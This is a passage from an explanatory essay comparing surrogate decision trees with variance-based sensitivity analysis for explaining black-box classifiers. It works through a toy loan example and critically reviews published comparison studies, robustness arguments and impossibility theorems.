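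The analyst can also add such cases to the data before growing the tree. If half the applicants are real and half have independent values of A and D, a split on A reduces the impurity four times as much as a split on D, which breaks the tie. TREPAN already generates such cases because it draws each input separately, and here its implausible applicants help to distinguish A from D. Bastani and colleagues' more realistic clusters would tend to keep A and D correlated and leave the tie in place.

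When the tree must stay small, this may also lower its fidelity on real applicants, because some of its few splits reproduce the classifier's behaviour on impossible ones.

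## What have side-by-side tests found?

When inputs are independent, a classifier's sensitivity indices limit how much importance an exact tree can give each input, but the limits can be wide, so only tests can show how closely the two methods agree on trained models. An ideal test would grow a surrogate tree from one classifier, calculate the classifier's sensitivity indices with the same query distribution, and compare the two rankings. The closest tests all change something else too, either by explaining two separately trained models or by defining importance in two different ways for a single model.

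### One network, two rankings

Monke and colleagues trained a neural network on each of eight data sets and compared different explanations of each network. They converted the network into a tree, used the tree to calculate how important each input was, and then calculated Shapley effects and SAGE values for the same network. Because they converted the networks instead of imitating them, surrogate error should not affect the comparison. Most of the networks were very small, with hidden layers of eight and four units, but the one for Forest Cover, a data set on types of woodland, had layers of 64 and 32.

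Each leaf of the tree holds the linear formula that the network follows in one region of the input space. An input's contribution to a prediction is its weight in that formula multiplied by its value. Monke and colleagues calculated global importance scores by averaging the size of this contribution over the cases in each region, and then over the regions. Because these scores don't come from the tree's splits, as impurity importance does, the limits that hold for impurity importance in an exact tree don't apply to them.

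They compared the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they tend to run in opposite directions.

| Data set | Inputs | Tree and Shapley effects | Tree and SAGE | Shapley effects and SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 0.878 | 0.855 | 0.988 |
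| California Housing | 8 | 0.196 | 0.107 | 0.978 |
| Iris | 4 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 0.978 | 0.955 | 0.978 |
| Wine Quality | 13 | 0.829 | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| Forest Cover | 54 | −0.410 | −0.437 | 0.965 |

The tree's ranking was close to those from Shapley effects and SAGE on five of the eight data sets, unrelated to them on Car Evaluation, and partly reversed on Forest Cover. Shapley effects and SAGE agreed almost perfectly throughout. Their agreement is weak evidence that both are right, because they use the same rule for dividing credit, Monke and colleagues ran both with the same software, and the two measure nearly the same thing when a model predicts well.

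The pattern in the table depends partly on how negative contributions are ranked. Monke and colleagues give each global contribution a plus or minus sign, according to whether the input raises or lowers the output on average. Ranking these signed values exactly reproduces the published agreement with Shapley effects for Car Evaluation, California Housing and diabetes diagnosis, so a large negative contribution seems to have counted as less important than no contribution. For example, the safety rating in Car Evaluation has a contribution of −3.47, the third largest in absolute value, but it ranks last by signed value and first by Shapley effects.

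Ranking the contributions by size alone raises agreement with Shapley effects to 0.42 on Car Evaluation and 0.29 on California Housing, but lowers it from 0.98 to 0.49 on diabetes diagnosis and from 0.88 to about 0.58 on diabetes progression. Of the seven smaller data sets, only the linear function, Iris and Wine Quality stay above 0.75.

Two of those three have so few inputs that a high score means little. Two random rankings of three inputs are identical one time in six, and two random rankings of four inputs score at least 0.825 just as often.

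Near-ties cause the opposite problem by lowering alpha even when neither method is wrong about which inputs matter. In the loan example, sampling error would decide the order of B and C in the rankings from both the surrogate tree and the sensitivity analysis. The two rankings would match half the time and have B and C swapped the other half, giving an average alpha of 0.79.

### Is the tree's answer the ground truth?

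Monke and colleagues treat the tree's importances as the ground truth and conclude that the other methods fail to reproduce it. Their simplest example is a network trained on a linear function:

y = 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃

Monke and colleagues expected the importances to be in the same proportions as the weights, which would make x₁ four times as important as x₂. When measured by Shapley effects, x₁ was at least twelve times as important. The researchers say that this gives x₁ too large a share and that Shapley effects underestimate every input.

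But variance grows with the square of the weight, so if x₁ and x₂ vary equally, x₁ should account for sixteen times as much variance as x₂. The reported magnitudes are also about right. The inputs averaged about 0.1, and if they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, each would have a variance of 0.0033. Before division by the total variance, the Shapley effects should then be 0.053 for x₁ and 0.0033 for x₂. The reported values were 0.055 for x₁ and, for x₂, 0.0045 in the network and 0.0035 in the tree. Both the Shapley effects and the tree-based method were correct, but only the Shapley effects measured shares of variance.

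Methods also differ in the baseline from which they measure contributions. In a test with a single input, the network learned to return the input's absolute value, which averaged 0.5. For an input of −0.3, the tree-based method gives a contribution of 0.3, because it measures from zero. SHAP measures from the average output, so it gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Adding each contribution to its method's baseline gives the correct output. Monke and colleagues kept this offset in their comparisons because they considered it part of how each method works. As a result, some of the very large differences they report between methods reflect only the choice of baseline, not the input's influence.

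The loan classifier shows how far weight times value can be from influence. The small network described earlier calculates

score = A + max(0, B + C − 1)

This network has two regions. For applicants who have both B and C, the formula is A + B + C − 1, so B and C contribute 1 each. For everyone else, the formula is A, so B and C contribute nothing. A contributes 0.5 on average in both regions. Only a quarter of applicants are in the first region, but the global score gives the two regions equal weight, so A, B and C all get an importance of 0.5. The Shapley effects for the same score are 57% for A and 21% each for B and C.

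Weight times value also depends on how the data are coded. Suppose 99 applicants in 100 have A. If 1 means having A, A's average contribution is 0.99. If 1 means lacking A, the contribution falls to 0.01, although the lender treats every applicant as before. A's contribution to the variance is 0.0099 either way. Weight times value makes most sense when zero means something is absent. Monke and colleagues rescaled every input from 0 to 1, so in their data zero usually just means the lowest value.

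On the classification tasks, the methods may also have explained different outputs. In Car Evaluation, the tree-based contributions were as large as 6.43, which suggests that they add up to the network's raw scores rather than to probabilities. Explaining a score instead of a probability can change which input ranks first, as it did for the lender with the fraud flag.

The low agreement on some data sets therefore doesn't show that Shapley effects misdescribe the networks. The test also didn't use the tree's splits or its impurity importances, so the high agreement on other data sets doesn't show that trees and sensitivity analysis usually agree.

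### The same outputs, different explanations

Monke and colleagues also ran each sensitivity method on both the network and its tree. The two should be the same function, so the results should match apart from sampling error. On the seven smaller data sets, Shapley effects differed by between 3% and 18% of their average size. On Forest Cover, Shapley effects differed by 321% and SAGE values by 141%.

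Monke and colleagues conclude that existing methods depend on how a model is implemented. But Shapley effects and SAGE use only a model's outputs, so if the network and the tree had given the same output for every query, only sampling error could have made their results differ. A difference of 321% is too large for that, given the reported error margins, so the tree and the network must have given different outputs for some queries.

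They could do so because Monke and colleagues had pruned the trees to save memory, keeping only the regions that contained at least one case from the training or test data. Even after pruning, the Forest Cover tree had more than 7.6 million nodes. It matched the network on every case in the data but was not guaranteed to match it on new combinations of inputs.

Sensitivity methods often create such combinations. These calculations probably did too, because some of the estimated Shapley effects are clearly negative. The average number of bedrooms in California Housing, for example, has an estimated effect of −0.0092 with an error margin of 0.0009. True Shapley effects can't be negative, so the software probably used marginal sampling to fill in missing inputs.

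Forest Cover is especially vulnerable to this because it records soil type and wilderness area as a long series of yes/no columns. Filling in columns separately can produce a patch of land with two soil types or none. The pruned tree could not reliably classify many of these impossible patches. For one soil type, the SAGE value was −0.37 in the tree and −0.0006 in the network, so this input made the tree's predictions much worse on mixed cases.

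This result is more useful than the comparison of rankings. The tree and the network agreed on all 581,012 real cases, so fidelity measured on those cases would have been perfect. Both were also 88% accurate on the test, yet their sensitivity results were very different. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with the loan tree that tests D, which matches every real applicant but fails on invented ones.

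### Formulas with known answers

Smith and colleagues took a different approach to ground truth in an experiment from 2022. They began with two formulas, one of which included an interaction:

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃x₄

They drew 1,000 cases from each formula, first with independent inputs and then with x₁ and x₂ perfectly correlated. They trained a random forest on each set of cases and scored eight sets of importances, some calculated from the forest and some from the formula. An importance scored 1 if it equalled the Shapley value calculated from the formula, and less the further it was from that value.

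Every method did best when the inputs were independent and the formula had no interaction. Correlation lowered the scores, most for Sobol indices, and interactions lowered them even more. The forest's own impurity and permutation importances did consistently well, including in the hardest case, which had both correlation and an interaction. Smith and colleagues strongly caution against using LIME and SHAP when either is present.

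In the second formula, x₃ and x₄ act only through their interaction, so a method that considers inputs one at a time would miss both. Together they account for 35% of the variance if the spreads Smith and colleagues list for the inputs are variances, and 78% if the spreads are standard deviations.

The good result for impurity importance is encouraging, but the choice of reference favours it. Shapley's rule divides credit equally between perfectly correlated inputs, as it did for A and D. A forest does much the same if its trees split on one or the other more or less at random. Even without correlation, impurity importances averaged over trees with random tests equal the Shapley effects, so those from a forest with some randomness should be fairly close to them.

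The scoring is also lenient. An explanation that gave all four inputs 25% each would score between 0.81 and 0.85 on average in the easiest case, depending again on how we read the spreads. A small difference in score near the top of the scale can therefore reflect a large mistake about which input matters most.

The study's design limits what it can show about surrogates. The forest was the model being explained, and its importances came from its own trees, so no separate model imitated it. The reference answers also describe the formula rather than the forest, so if the forest learned the formula badly, an accurate explanation of the forest would score badly too.

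In 2019, Harris and Grzes compared explanations of separately trained random forests and neural networks in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*. For forests, they counted how often each input appeared on the paths that a case followed through the trees. For neural networks, they used two methods. The first took the slope of the output with respect to each input. They call this sensitivity analysis, although it is a local measure and doesn't divide the output's variance among the inputs. The second, layerwise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and passes credit backwards through its connections to the inputs.

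In one test, Harris and Grzes used random class labels, which no input could help predict. They generated three data sets, ranging from 300 cases with six inputs to 3,000 cases with twelve. For each of 100 cases per data set, they trained a new model on all the other cases and ranked the inputs for the case left out. Both network methods gave the inputs similar average ranks in two of the three data sets. The forests consistently favoured some inputs over others. Harris and Grzes point out that a tree has to split on some input, so one that looks slightly better by chance can end up at the top.

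They describe the forests' preferences as incorrect. That is true of the data, since no input predicts a random label, but the explanations may still have described the forests correctly. A forest trained on noise learns accidental patterns, and its output depends on the inputs in those patterns. In the smallest data set, each forest trained on 299 of the same 300 cases, so the same patterns would have appeared in nearly all of them.

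The networks' even average ranks are also less reassuring than they look, because each explanation still ranks the inputs from first to last. Someone reading any one explanation would have seen a clear top input. The averages show only that the top input changed from case to case.

When the label depended on a single input, the forest methods ranked it as the most important, while relevance propagation identified it poorly at every data size. Part of the reason may be that relevance propagation, like the tree-based importances of Monke and colleagues, multiplies weights by values. In this test, the class depended on whether the input was below or above 0.5. The method would give an input close to zero almost no importance, even though its low value had decided the class.

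Harris and Grzes changed the model and the explanation method together, so we can't tell which of them caused a difference in rankings. They would have needed to apply one method, such as shuffling, to both the forests and the networks to separate the two effects.

### Many imitations of one forest

Mairhöfer and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a surrogate that copies a model's outputs also uses the same inputs. They compared 12 ways to summarise a random forest in a readable form, using 11 simulations and 67 real data sets. They trained each summary to represent a particular forest, then measured how far its predictions differed from the forest's and how far the inputs in its splits or rules differed from those on which the forest's trees split.

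The two measures often favoured different methods. In one simulation, eight of the 100 inputs affected the outcome and the other 92 were noise. The table shows the median number of each kind that each method used over 100 repetitions.

| Method | What it produces | Real inputs used | Noise inputs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node harvest | weighted set of overlapping rules | 7 of 8 | 0 of 92 |
| SIRUS | short list of weighted rules | 6 of 8 | 0 of 92 |
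| RuleFit | rules combined with linear terms | 5 of 8 | 0 of 92 |
| Linear model | weighted sum of inputs | 8 of 8 | 22 of 92 |
| Most representative tree | one tree taken from the forest | 8 of 8 | 92 of 92 |

Node harvest matched the forest's predictions best in this simulation. The most representative tree, which is the tree in the forest most similar on average to the others, matched them worst, although the inputs it used were closest to the forest's. That tree had 671 splits.

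The way a forest grows helps to explain why the best imitation ignored inputs on which the forest had split. At each split, these forests considered only ten of the 100 inputs, chosen at random. About 42% of the time, all ten would be noise, and the tree would have to split on one of them. With 500 trees, practically every noise input would appear somewhere in the forest. But the trees pick up different chance patterns, whose effects largely cancel out when the forest averages the trees' predictions.

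The second measure therefore shows which inputs appear in the forest's trees, not how much they influence its predictions. A noise input could appear in hundreds of trees and still have a total index close to zero. In that case, node harvest would be right to leave it out, even though this would make its choice of inputs less like the forest's. Mairhöfer and colleagues didn't calculate sensitivity indices for the forests, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

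In other cases, the summary and the forest probably did work differently. One simulation used an exclusive-or rule, like the lender who approves applicants with exactly one of A and B. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but the inputs it used had little in common with those the forest used. A method that builds a small new tree to resemble the forest's trees predicted nearly as well, and it picked out both inputs that mattered from the 18 that didn't.

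CART can miss this kind of rule, but the new tree could find the pair because it used the forest's own splits. An analyst who can only query a black box has no access to such splits.

A model can also match a classifier closely without being trained to imitate it. Mairhöfer and colleagues included an ordinary decision tree trained on the true outcomes rather than the forest's predictions. In one simulation, the models had to recognise digits on a faulty seven-segment display, with 17 noise inputs added. The ordinary tree agreed with the forest more closely than any of the methods designed to represent it, presumably because both had learned the same features of the digits. So a high agreement rate doesn't show that a surrogate has learned anything specific about the classifier it is meant to explain.

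### How much a small tree leaves out

For most of the tree methods, Mairhöfer and colleagues required each leaf to contain at least 10% of the training cases. This keeps the trees readable but limits how many inputs they can include. In one simulation, 50 yes/no inputs each had the same small effect on a numerical outcome. If each input is "yes" half the time, a tree can have only three levels of splits, because a fourth would leave about 6% of the cases in each leaf. Three levels contain seven splits, so the tree can use at most seven of the 50 inputs.

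Such a tree also explains only 6% of the variance in the sum of the 50 effects, because each input contributes 2% and each of the tree's three levels accounts for one input's share. A linear model needs 50 terms but can reproduce the whole sum, so it isn't surprising that methods with linear formulas imitated the forests best in the simulations with linear effects.

In another simulation, one input decided which of two groups of three inputs affected the outcome. The small tree built to resemble the forest included four of these seven inputs, the most a tree with four splits can use. Its explanation was short and contained no noise, but someone who took it as a complete list would have missed three inputs. Node harvest included six of the seven, but its sets of rules were often far too long to read comfortably, with around 100 conditions in some simulations.

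Results on the real data sets were similar. A method that puts a linear formula in each leaf of a tree came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes. On the 39 classification data sets, an ordered list of rules extracted from the forest had the best average result, followed by two kinds of surrogate tree. The most representative tree again matched the forest's choice of inputs most closely, and did particularly well when there were few inputs and no strong correlations among the numerical ones. When inputs are correlated, different trees can use different ones for the same purpose, so no single tree can represent them all.

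Many of these results are rankings, which show which method did better but not always by how much. The available software for six of the twelve methods could handle only numerical outcomes, and node harvest produced results for fewer than half of the data sets it was meant to cover. Mairhöfer and colleagues didn't tune the methods for each data set or measure whether a method would give the same explanation twice. Still, their study covers far more data sets than the others. They recommend judging a surrogate on its choice of inputs as well as its predictions.

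### Choosing among equally accurate surrogates

Engineers face the same problem when they use surrogates to explain slow simulations. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual practice of choosing the most accurate surrogate is unsafe, because equally accurate surrogates can depend on the inputs in different ways. An engineer might then base a design on a quirk of the surrogate, mistaking it for a physical effect. Saves and colleagues add that many explanation methods describe the surrogate without separating its own structure from the behaviour of the system it represents.

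Their remedy is to train several kinds of surrogate, explain each one, and compare the explanations with one another and with the original simulator. They apply it to a simulated hybrid-electric aircraft and to a model of how cities become segregated. The segregation model is random, so the same inputs can give different results. A surrogate may fit some of that noise, which may then appear in the explanation as the effect of an input. Most classifiers always return the same output for the same input, so they don't have this problem, but the warning about equally accurate surrogates still applies.

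Saves and colleagues also criticise the common practice of splitting one categorical input into several columns. Shapley's rule then treats each column as a separate player, even though the columns can't vary independently. The soil types in Forest Cover have this problem, and grouping them into a single input, as with A and D, would solve it.

Chlenski and colleagues found a similar gap in the language models they compared. But none of those models was trained to imitate another, so the study can't show how large the gap would be for a surrogate trained on the outputs of the classifier it explains.

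None of these studies compares the importances in a surrogate tree with the total indices of the classifier it imitates. Mairhöfer and colleagues came close, since they had a forest and a surrogate tree for each of 39 real classification tasks. Shuffling each input in both models would have shown whether the inputs missing from the tree influenced the forest.

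## If the two methods agree, is the explanation faithful?

Suppose an analyst runs a sensitivity analysis on the lender's classifier, grows a surrogate tree from its decisions, and finds that both methods rank A first. This looks like confirmation because the methods have different weaknesses. Sensitivity indices are subject to sampling error, while a tree can stop splitting too early or break a tie arbitrarily. If both rankings were wrong, we would expect them to be wrong in different ways.

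The general form of this argument comes from the philosophy of science. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, called a result robust if several independent ways of deriving or measuring it lead to the same answer. If each of m independent derivations fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ, so two derivations that each fail one time in five fail together one time in 25. The argument depends on the derivations being independent, and Wimsatt warned that when people wrongly presume independence, the robustness is an illusion.

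### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose a classifier has five inputs, and each method identifies the most influential one correctly 80% of the time. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other four. If the errors are independent, both methods are right in 64% of cases. Both are wrong in 4% of cases, but they pick the same wrong input in only a quarter of those, or 1% of all cases. They therefore agree in 65% of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 98.5% of the time.

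Now suppose that in 10% of cases a shared fault leads both methods to the same wrong input. For each method to stay at 80% overall, it has to be right in 89% of the remaining cases. Both are then right in 71.1% of all cases, and they pick the same wrong input by chance in 0.3% and because of the shared fault in 10%. The methods now agree in 81.4% of cases, but when they agree, their answer is wrong 12.6% of the time, up from 1.5% without the shared fault.

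| Cases with a shared fault | How often the methods agree | How often the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 67% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 73% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 81% | 87.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 80.0% |

Each method is right 80% of the time in every row. In the last row, both methods make the same errors, so the second adds no information.

Adding methods doesn't help if they have the same fault. If three independent methods agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. With a 10% shared fault, the figure is 86%, slightly lower than for two methods, because the fault always produces a unanimous answer, while three methods are less likely than two to all be right.

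Wimsatt's main example shows that a shared fault can go unnoticed for years. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms, and nearly all the models predicted that it would rarely matter. Some of these biologists were sympathetic to the idea and others were sceptical. Michael Wade then tested group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm selection among individuals. He went back to the models and found five recurring assumptions, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five.

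Philosophers still disagree about how often the independence condition holds. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) report that some critics think any agreement between models will prove worthless as evidence on closer inspection. Harris argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021) that a well-known defence of such agreement requires a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't have. Another approach is to check whether each new method rules out a competing explanation for the agreement so far. Harris finds limits to that approach too in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025).

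This debate is mainly about theoretical models, but its last suggestion is useful for explaining classifiers. A surrogate tree helps rule out sampling error in the sensitivity indices, particularly if the analyst grows it from a fresh sample. It doesn't rule out faults that affect both methods.

### Faults that both methods can share

Scholbeck and colleagues describe any explanation method as a function of the model, the data used to query it, and the method's own settings. An analyst who applies two methods to the same classifier usually gives both the same data, so only the methods and their settings differ.

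Both methods can be misleading when the query distribution is poor. Suppose the lender approves applicants with exactly one of A and B, but every applicant in the analyst's sample lacks A. B alone then determines every decision in the sample. A surrogate with one split, on B, has 100% fidelity, and the sensitivity analysis gives B a total index of 1 and A an index of 0. The two methods agree, but the surrogate gets every decision wrong for applicants who have A.

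Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, use the same rule to show how an explanation can hold in a sample and fail outside it. Their sample has two cases, both with the first input set to 0, and a second input of 0 seems to guarantee class 0. Adding one case with the first input set to 1 disproves this. Both methods can also make the same error when inputs are correlated, by crediting a duplicate input that the classifier never reads.

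The two methods can also share an encoding, meaning the way the analyst turns facts about an applicant into columns of numbers. If the analyst swaps the labels on columns A and B, both methods will rank B as the most influential input in the original loan classifier when it is really A. If the analyst splits a category, such as region, into many yes/no columns, each column may look unimportant in both rankings even if region as a whole matters most.

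The choice of output can cause the same kind of error. For the lender with the fraud flag, both methods rank the steady job first if the analyst studies probabilities, although only the flag can explain a refusal.

The methods also define importance in similar ways, so they have to agree when the inputs are independent and don't interact. In that case, agreement shows that the analyst did the calculations properly, but not that they chose the right query distribution or output. The near-perfect match between Shapley effects and SAGE in the tests by Monke and colleagues is weak evidence for a similar reason. People can also deliberately make both kinds of explanation misleading.

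Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept that several methods can agree and all be wrong. They therefore want each method to pass its own test before it is compared with others. The method should give similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for different models. Some popular methods fail the second requirement. One study they cite found that several kinds of saliency map, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a network, looked much the same for a trained network as for an untrained one with random weights. Agreement among such maps would show very little about what the network had learned.

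Schuster and Boge go further and say that when the right answer is unknown, consistency is generally the only way to make explanations more trustworthy. That seems too pessimistic when an analyst can query the classifier, because they can change an input and see whether the output changes. Schuster and Boge also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how well their criteria predict whether an explanation is correct.

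### What exactly do the methods agree about?

Two methods can agree in several ways, some much easier to achieve than others. Two random rankings of five inputs have the same top input one time in five, but the same complete order only one time in 120. On the loan classifier, two methods can agree in some ways and not in others. The tree in this table tests A, then B, then C.

| What is compared | Surrogate tree | Total indices | Do they agree? |
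|---|---|---|---|
| Top input | A | A | Yes |
| Full ranking | A, C, B | A, then B and C tied | Partly |
| Sizes for A, B and C | 0.600, 0.133, 0.267 | 0.800, 0.267, 0.267 | Only on C |
| Direction of A's effect | Having A leads to approval | Not given | No comparison possible |
| Interactions | B and C matter only without A | Not given separately | No comparison possible |

Comparing the total indices with the first-order indices would show that interactions exist, but not what they are.

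Even complete agreement about the ranking and sizes wouldn't reveal the classifier's rule. Suppose another lender approves applicants who have A and at least one of B and C. Under the original rule, A was enough by itself. The two lenders make different decisions about a quarter of applicants, namely those who have only A and those who have only B and C.

Both rules still have the same first-order indices, Shapley effects and total indices. A tree that tests A, then B, then C also gives the same impurity importances for both. Adding the direction of each effect doesn't distinguish the rules either, because all three facts improve an applicant's chances with both lenders.

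This is because we can turn one rule into the other by swapping yes and no for every input and then reversing the decision. Since each input is "yes" half the time, these changes leave all the variances the same.

The first lender would give a loan to an applicant who has A but neither B nor C, and the second would refuse. An analyst cannot distinguish these lenders by any importance score, but can do so from their surrogate trees, because the trees contain the rules. An analyst who uses a tree only to confirm a ranking loses this information.

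### How far do the impossibility theorems apply?

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that an analyst who uses certain explanation methods to infer how a model behaves may do no better than random guessing. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks. It applies to methods, such as SHAP, that divide a single prediction among the inputs and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each model.

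The loan classifier illustrates the difficulty, though it does not prove the theorem. For an applicant who has B and C but not A, the contribution of A is −0.21. The lender has already approved the loan, so acquiring A would change nothing, but the applicant might conclude from the negative contribution that it would help.

The theorem doesn't cover Sobol' indices or impurity importances, because they describe the classifier over a whole distribution of cases and aren't linear. If we doubled a model's score, a linear method would double every contribution, but the Sobol' indices would stay the same.

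Global measures have a similar limitation when used to answer a question about one person. The two lenders have identical indices but treat an applicant who has only A differently, so the indices alone can't predict that applicant's result, which a single query to the classifier would show. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* likewise recommends defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it.

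A more recent theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), does concern global rankings. Suppose a company trains the same kind of model several times. A and D are strongly correlated, and one run produces a model that relies more on A while another produces one that relies more on D. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, which a stable ranking can't do, and a complete ranking can't declare a tie. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

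This proof is valid but has little bearing on whether an explanation of one fixed classifier is faithful. If the lender's classifier uses A and not D, an analyst can say so. The result means that the explanation may become outdated when the lender retrains. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, but their paper is a preprint and needs careful reading. For example, it says the earlier theorem proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. They propose averaging importances over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which would explain the training procedure better than it explains any one classifier.

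### An explanation can miss what makes a model accurate

An explanation can be right about most of a model's behaviour and still miss the part that makes the model useful. Eshbaugh tested this on networks that predict numbers. For each network, he trained a linear surrogate to imitate its outputs and a second linear model to predict the true values directly. Fidelity is the R² between the surrogate's outputs and the network's, and the other columns in this table give each model's R² on the true values.

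| Data | Surrogate's fidelity | Network | Direct linear model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The artificial data followed y = x sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetric about x = 0, so the best straight line through it is flat. The surrogate's low fidelity correctly indicated that the surrogate explained nothing.

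On the insurance data, the surrogate had high fidelity but none of the network's advantage over a linear model. This can happen because the advantage was only nine percentage points. If the network's predictions were right on average for every kind of case, a surrogate that captured only their linear part would still have a fidelity of 0.78/0.87, or about 0.90. By the bound derived earlier, a surrogate with an R² of 0.92 can leave out an input with a total index of up to 8%, which is nearly as large as the network's entire gain over the linear model.

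The surrogate's worse performance than the direct linear model is harder to explain. If both were the best linear fits on the same cases, the network's errors would have to contain a strong linear pattern. Removing that pattern would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Such a simple correction seems unlikely to help that much, so some of the gap may come from how the models were trained or scored. Eshbaugh gives no error margins for this result.

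In a third experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the full range. Fidelity was about 0.65 for both middle and high incomes, but 0.29 for low incomes. The surrogate's root mean squared error was 0.199 higher than the network's for middle incomes and 0.086 lower for high incomes. Fidelity did not reflect this reversal because it compares the surrogate only with the network.

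These experiments used linear surrogates and no classifiers, so they don't show how often surrogate trees have the same problem. But the reasoning about the insurance data applies to any surrogate. If a complex model is only slightly more accurate than a simple one, a surrogate can imitate the complex model closely without capturing how it differs from the simple one.

### Should anyone explain a black box at all?

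The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should use readable models from the start. She reasoned that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and a reader may not know which. She also argued that when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, as in lending or criminal justice, readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.

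Rudin also gives an example, repeated by Schuster and Boge, in which two completely different predictions for the same picture had very similar saliency maps. Such a map shows which parts of the picture the network supposedly uses, but not why it gave one answer rather than the other. Importance scores have the same weakness, as the two lenders with identical indices show.

The argument about imperfect imitation applies to surrogates but not to sensitivity indices, which don't imitate the classifier. A's total index of 0.80 is an exact property of the lender's rule, even though it leaves out most of what the rule does. A surrogate can be useful despite its mistakes, because its fidelity limits how influential an input it omits can be.

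Another reply is that every explanation must balance faithfulness against simplicity. Schuster and Boge, following the philosopher Anders Søgaard, point out that the most faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description, which nobody could understand. How much detail to leave out depends on the purpose. A researcher looking for a fault in a medical model needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction. Even models that are readable when small become unreadable if they grow large enough.

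Some writers doubt that explanations are needed if a system has passed extensive tests. Schuster and Boge reply that it is unclear how much testing would be enough, or how varied it would have to be. A model may also pass for the wrong reason, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow.

Rudin's advice is persuasive for a lender that is still choosing a model. In Craven and Shavlik's test on heart disease, the extracted tree was nearly as accurate as the network, so a hospital could have used the tree and had no black box to explain. Eshbaugh's insurance network is a harder case, because both linear models were clearly less accurate. The advice also doesn't help a borrower or regulator who can't replace a classifier that somebody else chose, though they may be able to query it.

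## How can an explanation be checked before anyone relies on it?

An analyst can test an explanation in several ways before relying on it. The easiest tests reuse the classifier's existing predictions, and the hardest require realistic new cases and someone who understands the subject.

### Running the surrogate on the same cases

An analyst can check a surrogate by running it on the same rows as the sensitivity analysis, which uses a table of cases and copies of the table in which one input has new values. This takes almost no extra work because the classifier's outputs on those rows are already recorded. The analyst can then see how often the two models agree on each class, for ordinary and altered cases, and apply the same sensitivity measure to both models.

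Suppose the loan data again include D. D equals A for every real applicant, but the classifier never reads it. The table compares four possible surrogates with the classifier.

| Model | Fidelity, real applicants | Fidelity, A redrawn | Decisions changed by shuffling A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan classifier | – | – | 37.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 0% |
| Tree that tests only A | 87.5% | 87.5% | 50%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
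| Tree that tests D, then B, then C | 100% | 62.5% | 0%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 37.5% |
| Rule that requires A and at least one of B and C | 75% | 75% | 37.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 0% |
| Tree that tests A, then B, then C | 100% | 100% | 37.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 0% |

The fidelity of the tree that tests D falls when A or D is given new values, but not when B or C is, so the analyst knows to look at A and D. The rule that requires A and one other fact has the same sensitivity results as the classifier, so only its low fidelity shows that the two differ.

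A surrogate that passes both tests imitates the classifier well and depends on the same inputs to about the same degree, at least on the cases tested. It could still share a fault with the sensitivity analysis, such as a poor query distribution. Low fidelity is a good reason to reject a surrogate if it occurs on real cases. If it occurs only on altered cases, it is harder to interpret, because the classifier itself may behave erratically on them.

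### Finding out what the surrogate misses

The one-split loan tree disagrees with the classifier only about applicants who have B and C but not A. An analyst can see that pattern by listing the disagreements, because there are only three inputs. The pattern would be hard to see with fifty, and many of the listed applicants might share a value only because most applicants do.

A small sensitivity analysis gives a clearer answer. For each case where the surrogate and the black box disagree, the analyst replaces one input with a random draw from that input's overall distribution and queries both models again.

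| Input redrawn | Classifier's decision changes | Tree's decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 0% |

For these applicants, the classifier depends on B and C, which the tree ignores. The analyst has to draw the new values from all applicants, because everyone among the disagreements has B, and shuffling B within that group alone would change nothing.

Analysing disagreements can find any influential input that the tree ignores. If changing such an input changes the classifier's decision, the tree gives the same answer before and after, so it must be wrong one of those times. With two classes, it is wrong exactly once. When the inputs are independent, the wrong answer is equally likely to come before or after the change, which leads to an exact formula for any input the tree ignores:

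total index = (disagreement rate / output variance) × share of disagreements on which redrawing the input changes the classifier's decision

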